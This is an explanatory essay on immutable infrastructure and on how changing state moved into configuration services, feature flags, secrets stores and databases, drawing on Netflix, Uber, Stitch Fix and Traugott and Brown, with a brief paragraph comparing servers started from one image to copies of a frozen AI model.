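# How immutable infrastructure moved changing state instead of removing it, and what that suggests about frozen AI models

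## What is immutable infrastructure, and what was it meant to fix?

Immutable infrastructure is a way of running servers without changing them once they are in use. A server is a computer, physical or virtual, that runs programs for other machines over a network. When its software needs a security patch, a new setting or a new version, engineers build a new server that already contains the change, direct traffic to it and delete the old one. AWS's *REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, forbids all in-place updates, patches and configuration changes in production. The practice got its name around 2013 and is now the normal way to run containers, which are isolated packages holding a program and the files it needs.

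Engineers adopted immutable infrastructure because servers kept for years accumulate undocumented changes. Chad Fowler, a developer who was then moving his company's systems to the new practice, described how this usually happens in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013). During an outage, somebody edits a configuration file to restore service, intending to copy the edit into the official build instructions later. Somebody else sets up an essential cron job (a command that the machine runs on a schedule) and is the only person who knows about it. Operating system patches pile up, or nobody dares to apply them. After some years, operators can install new software only by following a particular manual routine. People fear changing or replacing the server because no written record contains everything that was done to it.

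Thoughtworks' *Moving to the Phoenix Server Pattern* describes how a team at the software consultancy got into this position. The team applied security updates to each live server every week. One update replaced the programming language Ruby with a newer version. The team's website needed the older version, but the outside archive that had supplied it had since deleted its copy. The site had to run from a disaster recovery server, normally one version behind, while the team sorted out the mismatch. Later an outage forced the team to replace its live servers. One of them was failing in a way that the others were not, and nobody could work out why, partly because no two servers were alike. The team also wasn't confident that it could rebuild them.

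Both problems involved state, which is any stored information that can change and that affects what a system does next. A line in a settings file, the installed version of Ruby and the forgotten cron job are all state. Configuration drift occurs when servers gradually diverge from their specification or from one another without a record of the changes.

### From repair to replacement

The earliest remedy was automatic repair. Tools such as CFEngine, Puppet and Chef compare a server with a written specification of how it should be set up, typically every half hour or hour, and put back whatever differs. If someone edits a managed file by hand, the next run undoes the edit.

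Such a tool manages only the items on its list, and *Configuration Synchronization* (2013) explains why nobody writes a complete one. Each entry takes work to write, test and maintain, and the work grows faster than the number of entries because the entries interact. Software packages automatically pull in other packages, so much of what is on a server was never named by anyone and may change without notice. Unwanted items are even harder to cover, because an engineer must name a stray file in advance for the tool to delete it, and the number of possible stray files has no limit. Teams therefore specify perhaps 5 or 20 per cent of the system, the part they care about most, and leave the rest as the operating system installed it. This usually works, but when it fails, the fault is in a part of the server that the tool never checks, and such failures become more likely as the server ages.

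Operators next began to regularly destroy servers and rebuild them from a known starting point. Martin Fowler's *Phoenix Server* (2012) popularised the term "phoenix server" for a server managed this way. The starting point is usually an image, which is a complete, versioned copy of a server's or container's software from which engineers can start any number of identical instances. Rebuilding removes drift everywhere on the disk, including the parts that nobody thought to list, because nothing from the old disk survives.

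In *Immutable Server* (2013), Kief Morris concluded that teams that rebuild their servers often should stop running repair tools on them between rebuilds. The tools do little good during a server's short life, and each run can introduce a change that nobody has tested on that machine. Morris defined an immutable server as one that nobody modifies after deployment and that a new instance replaces whenever something has to change. Fixes go into the base image, which goes through automated tests before new servers start from it.

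The practice existed before the name. Morris credited Netflix with being a leader in the practice but doubted that it used the term. Ryan (2013), in *Application Code Deployments with Aminator*, confirmed that Netflix built a new machine image for every code change.

### Divergent, convergent and congruent

The theory is older than either. In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) sorted all methods of managing computers into three categories and gave a question for identifying each.

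In a divergent infrastructure, live machines move away from any intended baseline. Divergence can be detected by asking staff how they make a change on running machines, how they add it to the build for new machines, and how they apply it to machines that were switched off that day. If the answers differ, the machines are diverging. Traugott and Brown thought virtually all enterprise infrastructures of their time were divergent.

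Convergent management, which includes the repair tools, moves machines towards a baseline. The number of files under management shows how much that baseline covers, and a few hundred files are only a fraction of the disk. The unmanaged rest may be harmless today, but whether it will interfere with a later change is undecidable, because nobody knows all the later changes or which files they will depend on. Staff also cannot tell when the last difference has gone, so they have to treat the job as permanently incomplete. Traugott and Brown still rated convergence far better than divergence, and they granted that repair tools detect and correct deviations on their own, which congruent systems do less readily.

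In a 2015 talk, John Willis, then at the container company Docker, described a case at the bank JP Morgan Chase. The bank was using repair tools on its machines and believed the machines were in their desired state. When it shortened the interval between checks to a few seconds, it found roughly a billion unplanned changes per day over about three days. Willis was recalling a report he had been shown and didn't break down the changes, so the number is not a reliable measurement, but even a thousandth of it would be a lot of change on machines that were supposed to be stable.

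A machine is congruent when it complies completely with a baseline that describes it fully. One test is to ask how the staff would rebuild their oldest and most complicated machine if it were destroyed. If an automated process could replay years of work in an hour, unattended, with only the users' data restored from backup tape, the machine is probably congruent.

This is defined by the contents of the disk, even though people care about how the machine behaves, because disk contents can be fully checked. A disk with *N* bits has 2^*N* possible states, a huge but finite number, and anyone can compare two disks bit by bit to see whether they match. No test covers a machine's behaviour on every possible input. Two machines may also behave alike today and still respond differently to next year's upgrade, because of a difference on disk that has not mattered yet.

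Traugott and Brown's definition leaves user data and log files out of the baseline, which describes only the part of the disk that administrators control. Customers' records are supposed to change, so a baseline that kept them fixed would make the machine useless. But this means two perfectly congruent servers can do different things if their data differ.

They sought congruence with a tool, isconf, that kept a journal of every change ever made to a class of machine and replayed it in the same order on each one. This was not yet immutable infrastructure, because isconf modified machines while they ran. They observed that copying a whole disk image avoids the problem of order, but administrators at the time went on changing the copies for years, so drift began again. Morris's rule amounts to copying the image and then never changing the copy.

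*Why Order Matters* bases its argument on long experience and a thought experiment about abstract computers, and Traugott and Brown said they had not proved it. Traugott had also written isconf, the only tool in production use that the paper called specifically congruent. But the paper's central claim about order is easy to check with a small example.

### Three changes in two orders

Suppose two servers start with identical disks and are due to receive the same three changes. Change A installs a web server. Change B installs a reporting program, whose package includes version 1 of a shared library, a file of code that several programs use. Change C installs a photo tool, whose package writes version 2 of that library to the same place. Server 2 is switched off on the day of change B and gets it late.

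| Step | Server 1 | Library on server 1 | Server 2 | Library on server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | A | none |
| 2 | B | version 1 | C | version 2 |
| 3 | C | version 2 | B | version 1 |

Both servers have now had the same three changes, and an inventory lists the same three packages on each. Yet the photo tool on server 2 runs with a library it was not built for. A repair tool that checks for the packages but not the library file finds nothing to fix. Months later, the staff try change D, which needs version 2, on server 1 first. It works there but fails on server 2.

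In *An Analysis of RPM Validation Drift*, Hart and D'Amelia (2002) found such collisions among packages for Red Hat Linux, a widely used operating system. They had expected to find packages with undeclared dependencies, but found only 13 such omissions among some 2,000 dependencies. The trouble came from conflicts and overlaps between packages, which could install different versions of the same library, so the machine's final state depended on the order of installation. A server that starts from a well-tested release can therefore end up, as packages are added, with a combination that nobody has tested.

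Testing every order is impractical. Three changes have 3! = 6 possible orders, which in this example produce only two different disks, depending on whether B or C comes last. Eight changes have 8! = 40,320 orders, and Traugott and Brown calculated that testing them all at an hour each would take 4.6 years. One of their own build scripts contained a sequence of 121 operations.

An engineer can instead apply A, B and C once, in that order, to a single machine, test the result and save its disk as an image. Two servers started from the image both have version 2 of the library. The order matters only while the engineer is building the image, because nobody repeats the steps afterwards. The image may still be wrong. If the report program cannot work with version 2, for example, it fails on the test machine and would fail in the same way on every copy, which makes the fault far easier to find.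 The two servers start in the same condition, but once they run, they write logs, hold different requests in memory and read settings from outside.

### What the practice achieved

The first gain was that each deployment started from a known state. When a deployment to a fresh server fails, the engineer can look for the cause in the latest change rather than in the server's whole history. *Virtual Machines Are Fleeting Things* makes this point from experience with a system that launched new machines for every build and deployment. Manual edits to a server also disappear with the next deployment, even if the person who made them has forgotten them.

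Testing also became more informative, because organisations deployed the same artifact they had tested. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, lists among the key benefits of containers that an organisation builds, tests and approves exactly the same artifact. Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run containers, has official documentation that likewise supports this practice. Its *Containers* page says that nobody should change the code of a running container, and that one should instead build a new image and recreate the container from it.

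Replacement also became easy enough to be routine. If a new version misbehaves, operators can go back to the previous image, which is unaltered. For the Thoughtworks team, this turned recovery from a dreaded job into an ordinary swap of servers. However, a quick change took about five minutes longer to get through each pipeline, and the cloud bill tripled while the team ran old and new servers side by side and kept replaced ones around. The team considered these minor drawbacks compared with having developers spend much of their day repairing servers.

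Companies are still moving to immutable infrastructure. Slack's *Shipyard*, published in July 2026, describes how the company ran Chef on tens of thousands of virtual servers for years and found drift inevitable on machines that it kept updating. Its new platform installs software when it builds the image, limits each server's lifespan, and marks a production server for eventual replacement if anyone logs in to it by hand. Slack calls the result "semi-immutable" because passwords and certificates still change on running machines. The company has not yet worked out how to move the servers that hold its data to the new platform.

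An AI model like those behind chatbots calculates its output from its input using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In a frozen model, the weights are not updated after release. Copies of a frozen model have the same weights, much as servers started from one image have the same files. The model's context, which is the text and other input it reads when producing an output, including its instructions, can differ from one use to the next.

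## Where did the changing state go?

An image fixes the files a server starts with, but it can't hold everything the server needs, because some of that information differs between copies or changes while the server runs. Morris allowed for this when defining the immutable server. According to *Immutable Server*, instances of the same kind should differ mainly in their configuration settings, which should come from outside the server, either as values the cloud platform attaches at launch or from a central registry. Morris advised teams to keep these settings few and to test changes to them where they could.

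### A checkout server from start-up to first request

An online shop might run its checkout service on several servers started from one image. When the cloud platform launches a new instance, the checkout program first reads the instance metadata, which are values the platform attached at launch that give the environment (production) and the region (Europe). It uses these to request the right settings from the configuration service, such as how long to wait for the payment provider. It then proves its identity to the secrets store and receives the database password and a key for the payment provider. Next it loads the current rules for its feature flags, one of which determines who gets a new way of calculating discounts. Finally, it looks up the addresses of the other services it needs and adds its own to the directory, after which customers' requests begin to arrive.

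When the first customer presses "pay", the program reads the customer's basket, the prices and the stock from the database, works out which flags apply to this customer, and calculates a total. It calls a tax service, a fraud-checking service and the payment provider, and any of their replies can change the price or stop the order.

| What the server reads | Who can change it | When the running server uses the new value |
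|---|---|---|
| Instance metadata | Whoever launches the server | Usually never; a replacement server gets the new values |
| Settings | Developers and operators | Within seconds or a minute, at the next fetch |
| Credentials | Security staff, or an automatic schedule | After a minute or so, or only after a restart, depending on how the program reads them |
| Feature flags | Developers and product managers | Within seconds |
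| Addresses of other services | Those services, as their servers start and stop | Usually within a minute |
| Database rows | Customers, shop staff and other programs | At the next query, or when a temporary copy expires |
| Replies of other services | The teams and companies that run them | At the next call |

Changing the image takes longer than most of this. *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* (Tkachenko, 2016) reported that at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, packaging the code took 3 to 4 minutes, building the image 7 to 12, and launching the new servers 5 to 10. A one-line correction would therefore take 15 to 26 minutes.

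Even the few values attached at launch can change how a server behaves. Netflix's *Building with Legos* (2011) describes how the company built and tested each image in its test environment, then moved it into production by changing its permissions. Because the image was the same in both environments, Netflix passed each server a small set of variables that included which environment it was in. Netflix acknowledges in a footnote that servers could therefore behave differently in production than they had in the test.

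### Behaviour as a function

The dependence can be written as a function. For a given request *x*, the checkout service's behaviour is

behaviour = *f*(*x*; *I*, *C*, *F*, *S*, *D*, *R*)

where *I* is the image, *C* the configuration (including the launch values), *F* the flags, *S* the secrets, *D* the data and *R* the replies of other services. Immutable infrastructure holds *I* constant between deployments. It puts no limit on how often the other five change.

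If the checkout service has 20 flags, each either on or off, the flags alone give a single image 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings. Traugott and Brown allowed an hour per test when they calculated how long it would take to try every order of installation. At that rate, testing every combination of flags would take about 120 years.

Most of those combinations don't need a test. If no flag affects what another one does, 21 tests are enough, one with every flag off and one for each flag turned on by itself. If flags interact only in pairs, there are 190 pairs to check. But nobody can be sure which flags are independent without understanding all the code they control. And since many flags apply only to chosen users, one server may run dozens of combinations in the same minute for different customers.

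### Databases

The database holds the records the shop would least like to lose: customers, orders, prices and stock. Programs usually see a change to these records the next time they query the database. Definitions of immutable infrastructure exclude such records. Tkachenko, for instance, applied the pattern to everything in an application "that is not data".

The records still have to be on some machine, and that machine runs software that needs updates. Morris listed several ways to separate the records from the server, including a virtual disk that operators detach from the old server and attach to its replacement, and a database service that another company maintains. *Continuous Delivery with Spinnaker* (Burns, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), a book by Netflix engineers, recommends immutable servers for cloud services but names databases as the case where the pattern may not suit. Before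 replacing a database server, a team has to ask whether another machine can take over without an interruption and how long copying the data would take. With very large datasets, replacement may cost too much.

In *Configuration management is an antipattern*, the text of a talk published by HackerNoon, former Netflix engineer Jonah Horowitz told people who exempted their database servers from immutable infrastructure that they weren't trying hard enough. Operators can keep the database files on a separate disk and replace everything else, as long as the new version of the database software can read the old version's files. Horowitz had seen this done. But this approach only makes the server replaceable. The records stay as changeable as before, as the shop wants them to be.

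Some database rows also work as settings. If the checkout program looks up the tax rate in a table, an employee can change what every customer pays by editing one row, without building a new image or adding an entry to the configuration service. Whether a company calls the tax rate "data" or "configuration" depends mostly on which team looks after it.

### Configuration services

A configuration service is a central store of settings that running programs read and staff can change without building a new image. Large companies have often written their own, including Facebook (Configerator), Uber (Flipr) and Airbnb (Sitar). The settings can be mundane, such as the maximum length of a name field or the web address of a map service (Maule 2021, *Flipr*).

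Programs generally read a nearby copy of the settings, because querying the central store for every value would be slow and would fail whenever the store did. At Uber, intermediate servers keep copies of the settings. A helper program on each machine fetches changes from these servers and writes them to the machine's disk, and a library inside each service reads the settings from disk into memory and watches for updates. Qiu, Teng and colleagues describe a similar design at Airbnb in *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale*, where a helper beside each service periodically fetches the settings that the service has subscribed to. At both companies, services can keep running with the last copy they received if the central system goes down.

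So a running server's disk does change, even where nobody modifies the deployed software. *Fast, Safe, and Reliable* (Nguyen, 2019), a talk, describes how Yelp's system also distributed settings as simple files to thousands of servers. Unlike the hand-edited file that Fowler complained about, each of these files is a copy of a central original, so anyone can find out what it should contain. But Uber's changes reach machines at different times, so two servers with the same image may follow different settings for a while.

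Not everyone followed Morris's advice to keep outside settings few. When Maule wrote, Flipr managed over 350,000 active settings for more than 700 services on over 50,000 machines. The settings changed about 150,000 times a week, or roughly once every four seconds. Many of these changes must have been trivial, and Maule doesn't say how many altered anything a customer could see. Still, no company builds and tests a new image every four seconds to make such small adjustments.

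### Feature flags

A feature flag is a stored switch that turns already deployed code on or off, for everyone or for chosen users. Companies often keep flags in the configuration service, and programs read them the same way they read other settings. Unlike an ordinary setting, which adjusts a number or an address, a flag selects which part of the code runs.

Maule describes a typical release at Uber. Developers deploy the new code behind a flag set to "false", so nothing changes for anyone. They then set the flag to "true" for two chosen users in one city. If this goes well, they extend it to the registered testers in that city, then to more cities, and eventually to everybody. At any stage they can return to the old behaviour within seconds by editing the flag again. Customers get the new feature only when somebody changes this stored value, even though the code is already on the servers.

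The value can be elaborate. Flipr's rules can depend on the user, the place, the time, the type of device, the version of the app and other facts known only when the request arrives, and developers can combine these conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Such a rule is in effect a small program outside the image, but it can only choose among behaviours that the image already contains. For example, if the checkout code has two ways of calculating a discount, a flag can select either one but can't add a third.

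### Secrets stores

A secrets store holds passwords, keys and certificates and supplies them to programs when they run. Burns and colleagues say it should hold items such as database passwords, access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, client certificates and private keys, and they advise replacing certificates regularly. The products they mention include HashiCorp's Vault and the secrets system built into Kubernetes.

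A server has to identify itself before it can receive a secret. If every server starts from the same image, storing a password in that image would expose it to anyone with a copy. Cloud platforms instead assign a role to the server and give it temporary credentials for that role. At Netflix, as Burns and colleagues explain, the deployment tool Spinnaker signed each group of servers it launched, and the servers used the signature to prove their identity to Metatron, the company's internal credential system.

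How soon a running program uses a replaced password depends on whether Kubernetes supplies the password as a file or as an environment variable, which is a named value that a program receives when it starts. The environment variable keeps its old value until the container restarts. Kubernetes updates the file while the container runs, normally within a minute or two, but the program must read the file again to get the new password.

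Like the other inputs, secrets can change what a program does, not just whether it can open a database. Payment providers commonly issue one key for testing and another for real transactions. The same checkout service image simulates a sale when given the test key and charges the customer's card when given the real one.

### The record of what should be running

The four stores determine how an instance behaves once it is running. In a container system, an orchestrator such as Kubernetes controls which image each instance starts from and how many instances there are. It starts, places and replaces containers across many machines. Kubernetes keeps its records in etcd, a small database usually copied across several machines. One record might specify ten containers of the checkout service from image 41.

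An engineer deploys image 42 by changing the record. Kubernetes compares the record with what is running, finds ten containers with the wrong image, and replaces them step by step. It works like the old repair tools, except that it replaces whole containers that don't match instead of correcting them. The software in a container never changes, but the record has to change for anyone to deploy a new version.

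In systems built on virtual machines, the equivalent is the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. Stitch Fix launched a full set of new servers next to the old ones, waited for them to pass their health checks, attached them to the load balancer and detached the old set. Until someone destroyed the old servers, both versions existed unmodified, and the load balancer's list of servers determined which one customers used.

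Image tags are another changeable record. An image has a digest, a long number calculated from its contents, which changes if even one byte changes. Since digests are hard to read, people give images tags, such as "checkout:stable", and the registry that stores the images records which digest each tag refers to. In many registries, anyone with permission can point an existing tag at a different image. Containers that are already running don't change, but a container started tomorrow from the same tag may run different software from one started today. A team can prevent this by specifying the digest. Tags remain popular because they are a convenient way to request the current stable image. O'Reilly's *Structuring Deployments as Pipelines* describes one Spinnaker step that tags an image and another that can find an image by its tag.

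### What moved, and what was new

Immutable infrastructure moved only part of this state off the server. Some of it, such as customer records, was already elsewhere. Shops kept their orders in a database on a separate machine long before anyone talked about immutable servers, and the payment provider's computers were never under the shop's control.

Settings, logs, login sessions and credentials did move. They used to be in the server's files or memory, and a company that destroys its servers every few days has to store them elsewhere or lose them. Morris suggested sending logs to a central log server. Stitch Fix used Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that shuts down servers at random, to make sure developers kept such data off the servers. Every hour it terminated a server in some of the company's services, but never more than one a day in any service. If a developer had kept customers' data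 on that server, the data disappeared, and the developer rewrote the program to store it elsewhere.

This reduced what engineers could learn from a description of the server's software. Traugott and Brown's baseline covered the part of the disk that administrators controlled, including the settings files. Today, an engineer may know which image a checkout server runs but not how long the server will wait for the payment provider.

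The remaining state had not been state before. Yelp built its system because its developers didn't want to deploy an application just to change the values of some constants. A constant is a value written into the code, and in an immutable system the code is in the image. By letting its services reload these values while running, Yelp took them out of the fixed part and made them changeable. Flags do the same on a larger scale. A developer who would once have replaced the old code for discounts with the new code now ships both, along with a new stored switch.

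Immutable servers did not cause all of this. Flags and dynamic settings work just as well on a server that somebody patches by hand, and companies had other reasons to want quick changes. But engineers who adopted immutable servers did consider flags and dynamic settings part of the approach. *Configuration Management is an anti-pattern*, Horowitz's slides for the talk about databases and images, lists the tools that the approach required. They include software for building and deploying images, service discovery, and "Dynamic Configuration (Feature Flags/Fast Properties)". In 2013, Ryan explained how Netflix built an image for every code change. Ross McFarlane, an outside developer, liked the idea and replied that his team would be ready once it had worked out how to get dynamic configuration to the servers. He was looking at a Netflix tool called Archaius.

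### Netflix's fixed images and changeable properties

When Netflix began moving to Amazon's cloud, it updated servers in place. Engineers selected servers in a web-based tool, which stopped the web server program, copied in the new files and restarted the program. *Building with Legos* describes the automated system that replaced this process. The new system built the application, installed it on a copy of a standard operating system and saved the result as a machine image. Netflix decided against repair tools such as Chef and Puppet because it wanted to reduce the number of other machines that production servers depended on, to deploy exactly what it had tested, and to make it impossible for people to change or install things in production. The post acknowledges that this last restriction may seem harsh but says it hardly matters if a team can build a new image fast enough.

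Netflix's early method of building an image copied the entire disk to and from Amazon's storage service and took 15 to 20 minutes, according to *AMI Creation with Aminator* (2013). The company rewrote its tools twice, and by July 2013, Ryan said, adding an application to the standard image took no more than five minutes. The Aminator post also describes a strict principle from the early days of the move, that an image should be "discrete and hermetic". New servers had to start quickly when traffic rose, so they should not depend on any external service, including configuration services.

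In June 2012, ten months after *Building with Legos*, Netflix released Archaius, a library for changing the behaviour of services while they ran. In July, Netflix (2012) listed Archaius among its open-source tools, alongside Asgard, the program it then used to deploy its images. Wang and Tonse explained in *Announcing Archaius* that Netflix wanted to alter deployed services without restarting them, because updating a fixed setting meant pushing a change to the servers and made the service less available.

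Archaius combines several sources of settings in a fixed order of priority. Suppose a file inside the image sets the number of film covers in a row to 10, and a database table outside it, with higher priority, sets it to 5. The program uses 5, but if somebody deletes the database entry, it goes back to 10 the next time it checks. Wang and Tonse gave the number of covers as one of their examples and showed a database table as the source in their diagram. The servers had to check for changes themselves because cloud servers came and went too often for a central system to keep a list of where to send each change. Netflix's sample code for a later version of Archaius fetches the settings every 30 seconds. Spring Cloud's *External Configuration* notes that a source can also push changes to the program.

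Wang and Tonse's other uses ranged from routine maintenance to changing what customers saw. Engineers could make one service wait longer for another, or turn on more detailed logging for a malfunctioning service and turn it off afterwards. They could turn features on or off by country or device, and apply a change to one server, one region or every server that ran an application. A short piece of sample code reads a property and displays a long description of a film if the property has a certain value, and a short one otherwise. Both versions are in the image, and a row in a database determines which one the viewer gets.

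Default values inside the image reconcile this with the rule that an image should not depend on a configuration service. With them, a server can start and serve customers even when the outside source is unavailable, and pick up any changes once it can reach that source. The image is then self-sufficient at start-up, which is when Netflix was most concerned about speed, but it no longer determines by itself what the server will do an hour later.

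Netflix kept both practices. Netflix's *Moving from Asgard to Spinnaker* (2015) still treats the machine image as what a team deploys, and Dice's *Watch How Netflix Updates Its Cloud Code* (2016) reported that the company made a new image for each deployment instead of modifying running instances. Its systems for changing behaviour from outside have become more capable. sysdesign-wiki's *Netflix Gutenberg* summarises a company post from May 2026 about the services that direct requests to Netflix's machine-learning models. Researchers use JavaScript to write the rules for experiments and for dividing traffic. Netflix converts the rules into a data file and publishes it, and the running services load the new version without a restart or a code deployment.

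## Why did the state move instead of disappearing?

One explanation is that a system needs some state to do its job. A shop has to remember its orders, so if its servers are disposable, it must keep them somewhere else. The other explanation is that building and deploying an image is slow, so people find quicker ways to change what a running system does. If only the need for records mattered, a company with immutable servers would keep customers' data outside them and not much else. If slowness matters too, the company should also keep many things outside that could have been in the image. Uber's 350,000 settings suggest that slowness matters a good deal.

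### State the shop can't do without

In *Out of the Tar Pit*, an essay on why large programs are hard to understand, Moseley and Marks (2006) imagined an ideal world in which nobody has to worry about speed and programming tools provide all the general support anyone could want. They called the state that a system would still need in that world essential, and all other state accidental, meaning non-essential.

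Information is essential state if people supply it and the system may need it again later. If the system can recalculate something from that information, the stored result is accidental state, even when users want to see it. If users don't know what something is, it can't be essential to their problem.

A customer's order is therefore essential. The number of units left in stock is accidental, because the shop could work it out from past deliveries, sales and returns, though doing so each time somebody opened a product page would be impractical. Moseley and Marks accepted that real systems need some accidental state of this kind, either because recalculation is too slow or because storing the result is the most natural way to write the program. The number of seconds the checkout service waits for the payment provider is also accidental, because no customer asked for it.

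Their advice was to avoid accidental state where possible and to separate whatever remains from the program's logic. By that standard, keeping orders in a database away from the servers is good design. The settings are harder to justify. The essay gives two practical reasons for keeping accidental state, running speed and ease of expression, and wanting to change a live system quickly is neither. If the waiting time were a constant in the image, the shop would serve its customers just as well until somebody wanted to change it.

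Flags can be accidental or essential state. One that hides half-finished discount code is accidental, but one that gives paying members an extra feature is essential because it depends on who has paid, which the shop has to record.

### What practitioners made of it

Supporters of immutable infrastructure acknowledged that databases were an exception. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, Chad Fowler, then chief technology officer at the company behind the to-do app Wunderlist, called relational databases "cheats". He thought it was possible to run them immutably but hadn't found it worth the effort, so his company was moving more and more of them to managed services such as Amazon's RDS. He wanted his infrastructure to consist only of parts his team could replace completely and parts it didn't manage directly. That is a sensible division of labour, but Amazon's staff still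 have to maintain the database servers.

Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of HashiCorp, said on the same panel that servers without state are extremely easy to make immutable, but databases are much trickier because destroying the server may destroy the data. Both men were describing essential state, and neither suggested that better tools would get rid of it.

Mark Burgess objected to the idea of immutable infrastructure. He thought "immutable" was a misnomer, since a machine that never changed would be useless. A server gets its network address after it starts, programs on it crash, and people launch new ones. An operator therefore can't tell what state a machine is in from its disk image version alone, because the state also depends on what has happened to the machine since start-up. Burgess preferred to start from a planned image and let a configuration tool make the remaining changes.

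Julian Dunn similarly argued in Chef's *Immutable Infrastructure* that customers' data changes constantly and can't be thrown away and rebuilt from a known good image, because no such image exists. Kubernetes keeps its records in etcd, which can also send settings to running containers. Dunn suggested that etcd would be of little use if the values in it never needed to change.

Burgess had founded CFEngine and Dunn worked for Chef, and both companies sold configuration tools that immutable servers threatened to make redundant. Hashimoto had a commercial interest on the other side, since he had created Packer, a program for building images. Burgess and Dunn's interests are a reason to read them carefully, but their claims about state are correct.

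Their remedy is less convincing. Dunn concluded that since full immutability is impossible, companies need configuration management to keep the parts they care about in a known state. But Chef can't check whether a customer's order is right, or whether somebody has put a bad value into etcd. It can correct the files it is set up to manage, but an image already determines most of those. Dunn conceded that Chef's users describe only part of each machine and don't worry about the rest, which is how servers came to drift in the first place.

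Burgess also asked why a machine should accept changes from DHCP, the service that assigns network addresses, but not from CFEngine. The best answer is probably that DHCP can change a few network settings, while a repair tool like CFEngine can change the software that the team has just tested. He also predicted that immutable infrastructure could not become mainstream unless all software became stateless. It did become mainstream, at least for containers, even though most software still has state, because companies only had to take the state out of the parts they wanted to replace.

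### Rebuilding takes minutes, and a setting takes seconds

*Continuous Configuration at the Speed of Sound*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels, describes how slow a release could be in Amazon's early years. The shop was once a single program of more than a gigabyte that took over a day to compile. So much time passed between a change and its effect that developers had trouble connecting the two.

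Image builds are far quicker than that. At the file-sharing company WeTransfer, a new machine image is ready about ten minutes after the build starts, though servers still have to start from it. At Netflix, a developer's finished change reaches servers in several regions in about sixteen minutes, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *How Netflix Builds and Deploys Code Using Nebula, Jenkins, Spinnaker, and AWS*, a summary of a Netflix post. This is close to Stitch Fix's fastest time. By contrast, engineers at Meta can change a setting and see the result across more than a million servers within seconds, according to the company's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*.

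Suppose the checkout service takes 200 orders a minute, and a fraud-checking service it depends on stops responding, so every order fails. The shop decides to skip the check for now. If skipping it requires a new image, which takes 16 minutes, 3,200 orders fail. If the servers fetch their settings every 30 seconds, at most about 100 fail.

The comparison slightly overstates the speed advantage of changing settings, because the sixteen minutes include automated tests and the few seconds may not. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), The Morning Paper's summary of a paper by Facebook engineers, reports that a configuration change there spent about ten minutes in trials before general release. A team that tests its settings as carefully as its images loses much of that advantage.

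Amazon's history suggests that faster builds would not bring the settings back into the image. The company split its large program into many small services, which its teams could release faster and more often. But the settings were in the code, so changing one still meant redeploying or restarting a service, and Amazon found this too slow for reacting to live events. It built a central system from which running programs fetch their settings. Netflix also made its builds several times faster and kept its changeable properties. During an outage, a new image would be as fast as a changed setting only if it could be built, tested and running everywhere within seconds.

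Fowler told the panel that ideally nobody should ever change a running server, but that replacing one was still slower than fixing it in place. He therefore planned to allow emergency repairs and automatically mark any repaired server for replacement. His team had already done this by hand, and he called it an "ugly optimization".

### Other reasons to keep things outside

Some state is kept outside the image because the same image has to work in both the test environment and production, which have different databases and payment accounts. WeTransfer's and Netflix's servers get these settings when they start. Immutable infrastructure itself creates this need for outside state, so faster builds wouldn't remove it.

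Credentials also change, because certificates expire and companies replace passwords on a schedule or after a leak. If the database password were in the image, every password change would require building a new image and replacing every server. It would also interfere with rollback, one of the main benefits of images. An operator who returned to last month's image during an outage would also restore the old password, and the database would refuse the connection.

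Emergency switches are the clearest example of state that must change quickly. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes an online retailer that could turn off many non-critical features in its purchasing process just before launching a high-demand product. Such a switch is useful only if operators can change it much faster than they can release software.

Treating some users differently from others is a weaker reason to keep state outside the image. A program can show a new feature to 1 per cent of customers by doing arithmetic on their account numbers. That rule can be in the image, because the program can make a fresh decision for each request without changing the rule. For experiments, Hodgson notes, changing the rule halfway through would probably ruin the statistics anyway. Information about the customer, such as whether she has paid for the premium version,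 does have to be outside.

Hodgson recommends keeping flag settings with the source code and changing them through a new release wherever the flag's purpose allows. Testers then have fewer combinations to check, because the release fixes the flags' values. A flag that only hides unfinished work can usually wait for the next release. So a fair number of the flags in outside stores are probably there only because it makes them convenient to change.

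### Did immutability cause the move?

The advice to use flags predates Netflix's description of its machine images by more than a year. The Agile Admin's *Velocity 2010* (2010), a set of conference notes, records the advice to use flags for releasing almost-finished code and to keep all the switches in one place.

The photo-sharing site Flickr used flags without immutable servers. According to Flickr's *Flipping Out*, its developers all worked on one shared version of the code, which they deployed to production several times a day. A feature that took months to write therefore sat unfinished on the live servers, behind a flag set to "false". The post recommends flags partly because launching a feature no longer meant copying a lot of new code to the production servers, which suggests that Flickr updated its machines in place. Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration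 was worth it* (2012) recalls that the site's redesigned homepage ran out of sight for ten days before it was launched by turning on a switch.

Central configuration also has other causes. Hodgson says that programs took switches from start-up options and environment variables long before anyone spoke of feature flags. Organisations moved these switches into shared databases, and later into specialised stores such as etcd, because it is hard to keep files consistent across many servers. That problem comes from the number of machines, whether people patch them or replace them. The name etcd reflects the need to configure many machines. Its documentation explains that the name combines "/etc", the folder where a Unix machine keeps its configuration, with "d" for "distributed".

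People who made images immutable often planned a changeable store to go with them. The State of Me's *Excited about etcd* (2013) describes CoreOS as a bare operating system that could stay nearly static, and calls etcd, its changeable store, probably the most important part of the project. In *Build a Cloud Platform Using NetflixOSS*, Quinn (2014) designed a platform whose servers ran from finished images, with Netflix's Archaius library overriding their settings while they ran.

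The most likely explanation is that people already wanted to make quick changes and could do so either by editing something on the server or by changing a value in a central store. Immutable infrastructure prohibited the first, so more changes went through the second. This explanation is based on the order of events and on how the systems work. Estimating how many settings are stored outside the server for this reason would require comparing similar companies with and without immutable servers.

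| State | Would it be outside the server anyway? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' records and other services' replies | Yes | They were outside long before immutable servers |
| Flags for launches and experiments | Often | Flickr used them on servers that it apparently updated in place |
| Settings shared by many servers | Probably, at large companies | Files are hard to keep consistent across many machines |
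| Settings that differ between test and production | Mostly not | One image has to work in both |
| Passwords and certificates | Less often | They could stay in a file on a long-lived server |
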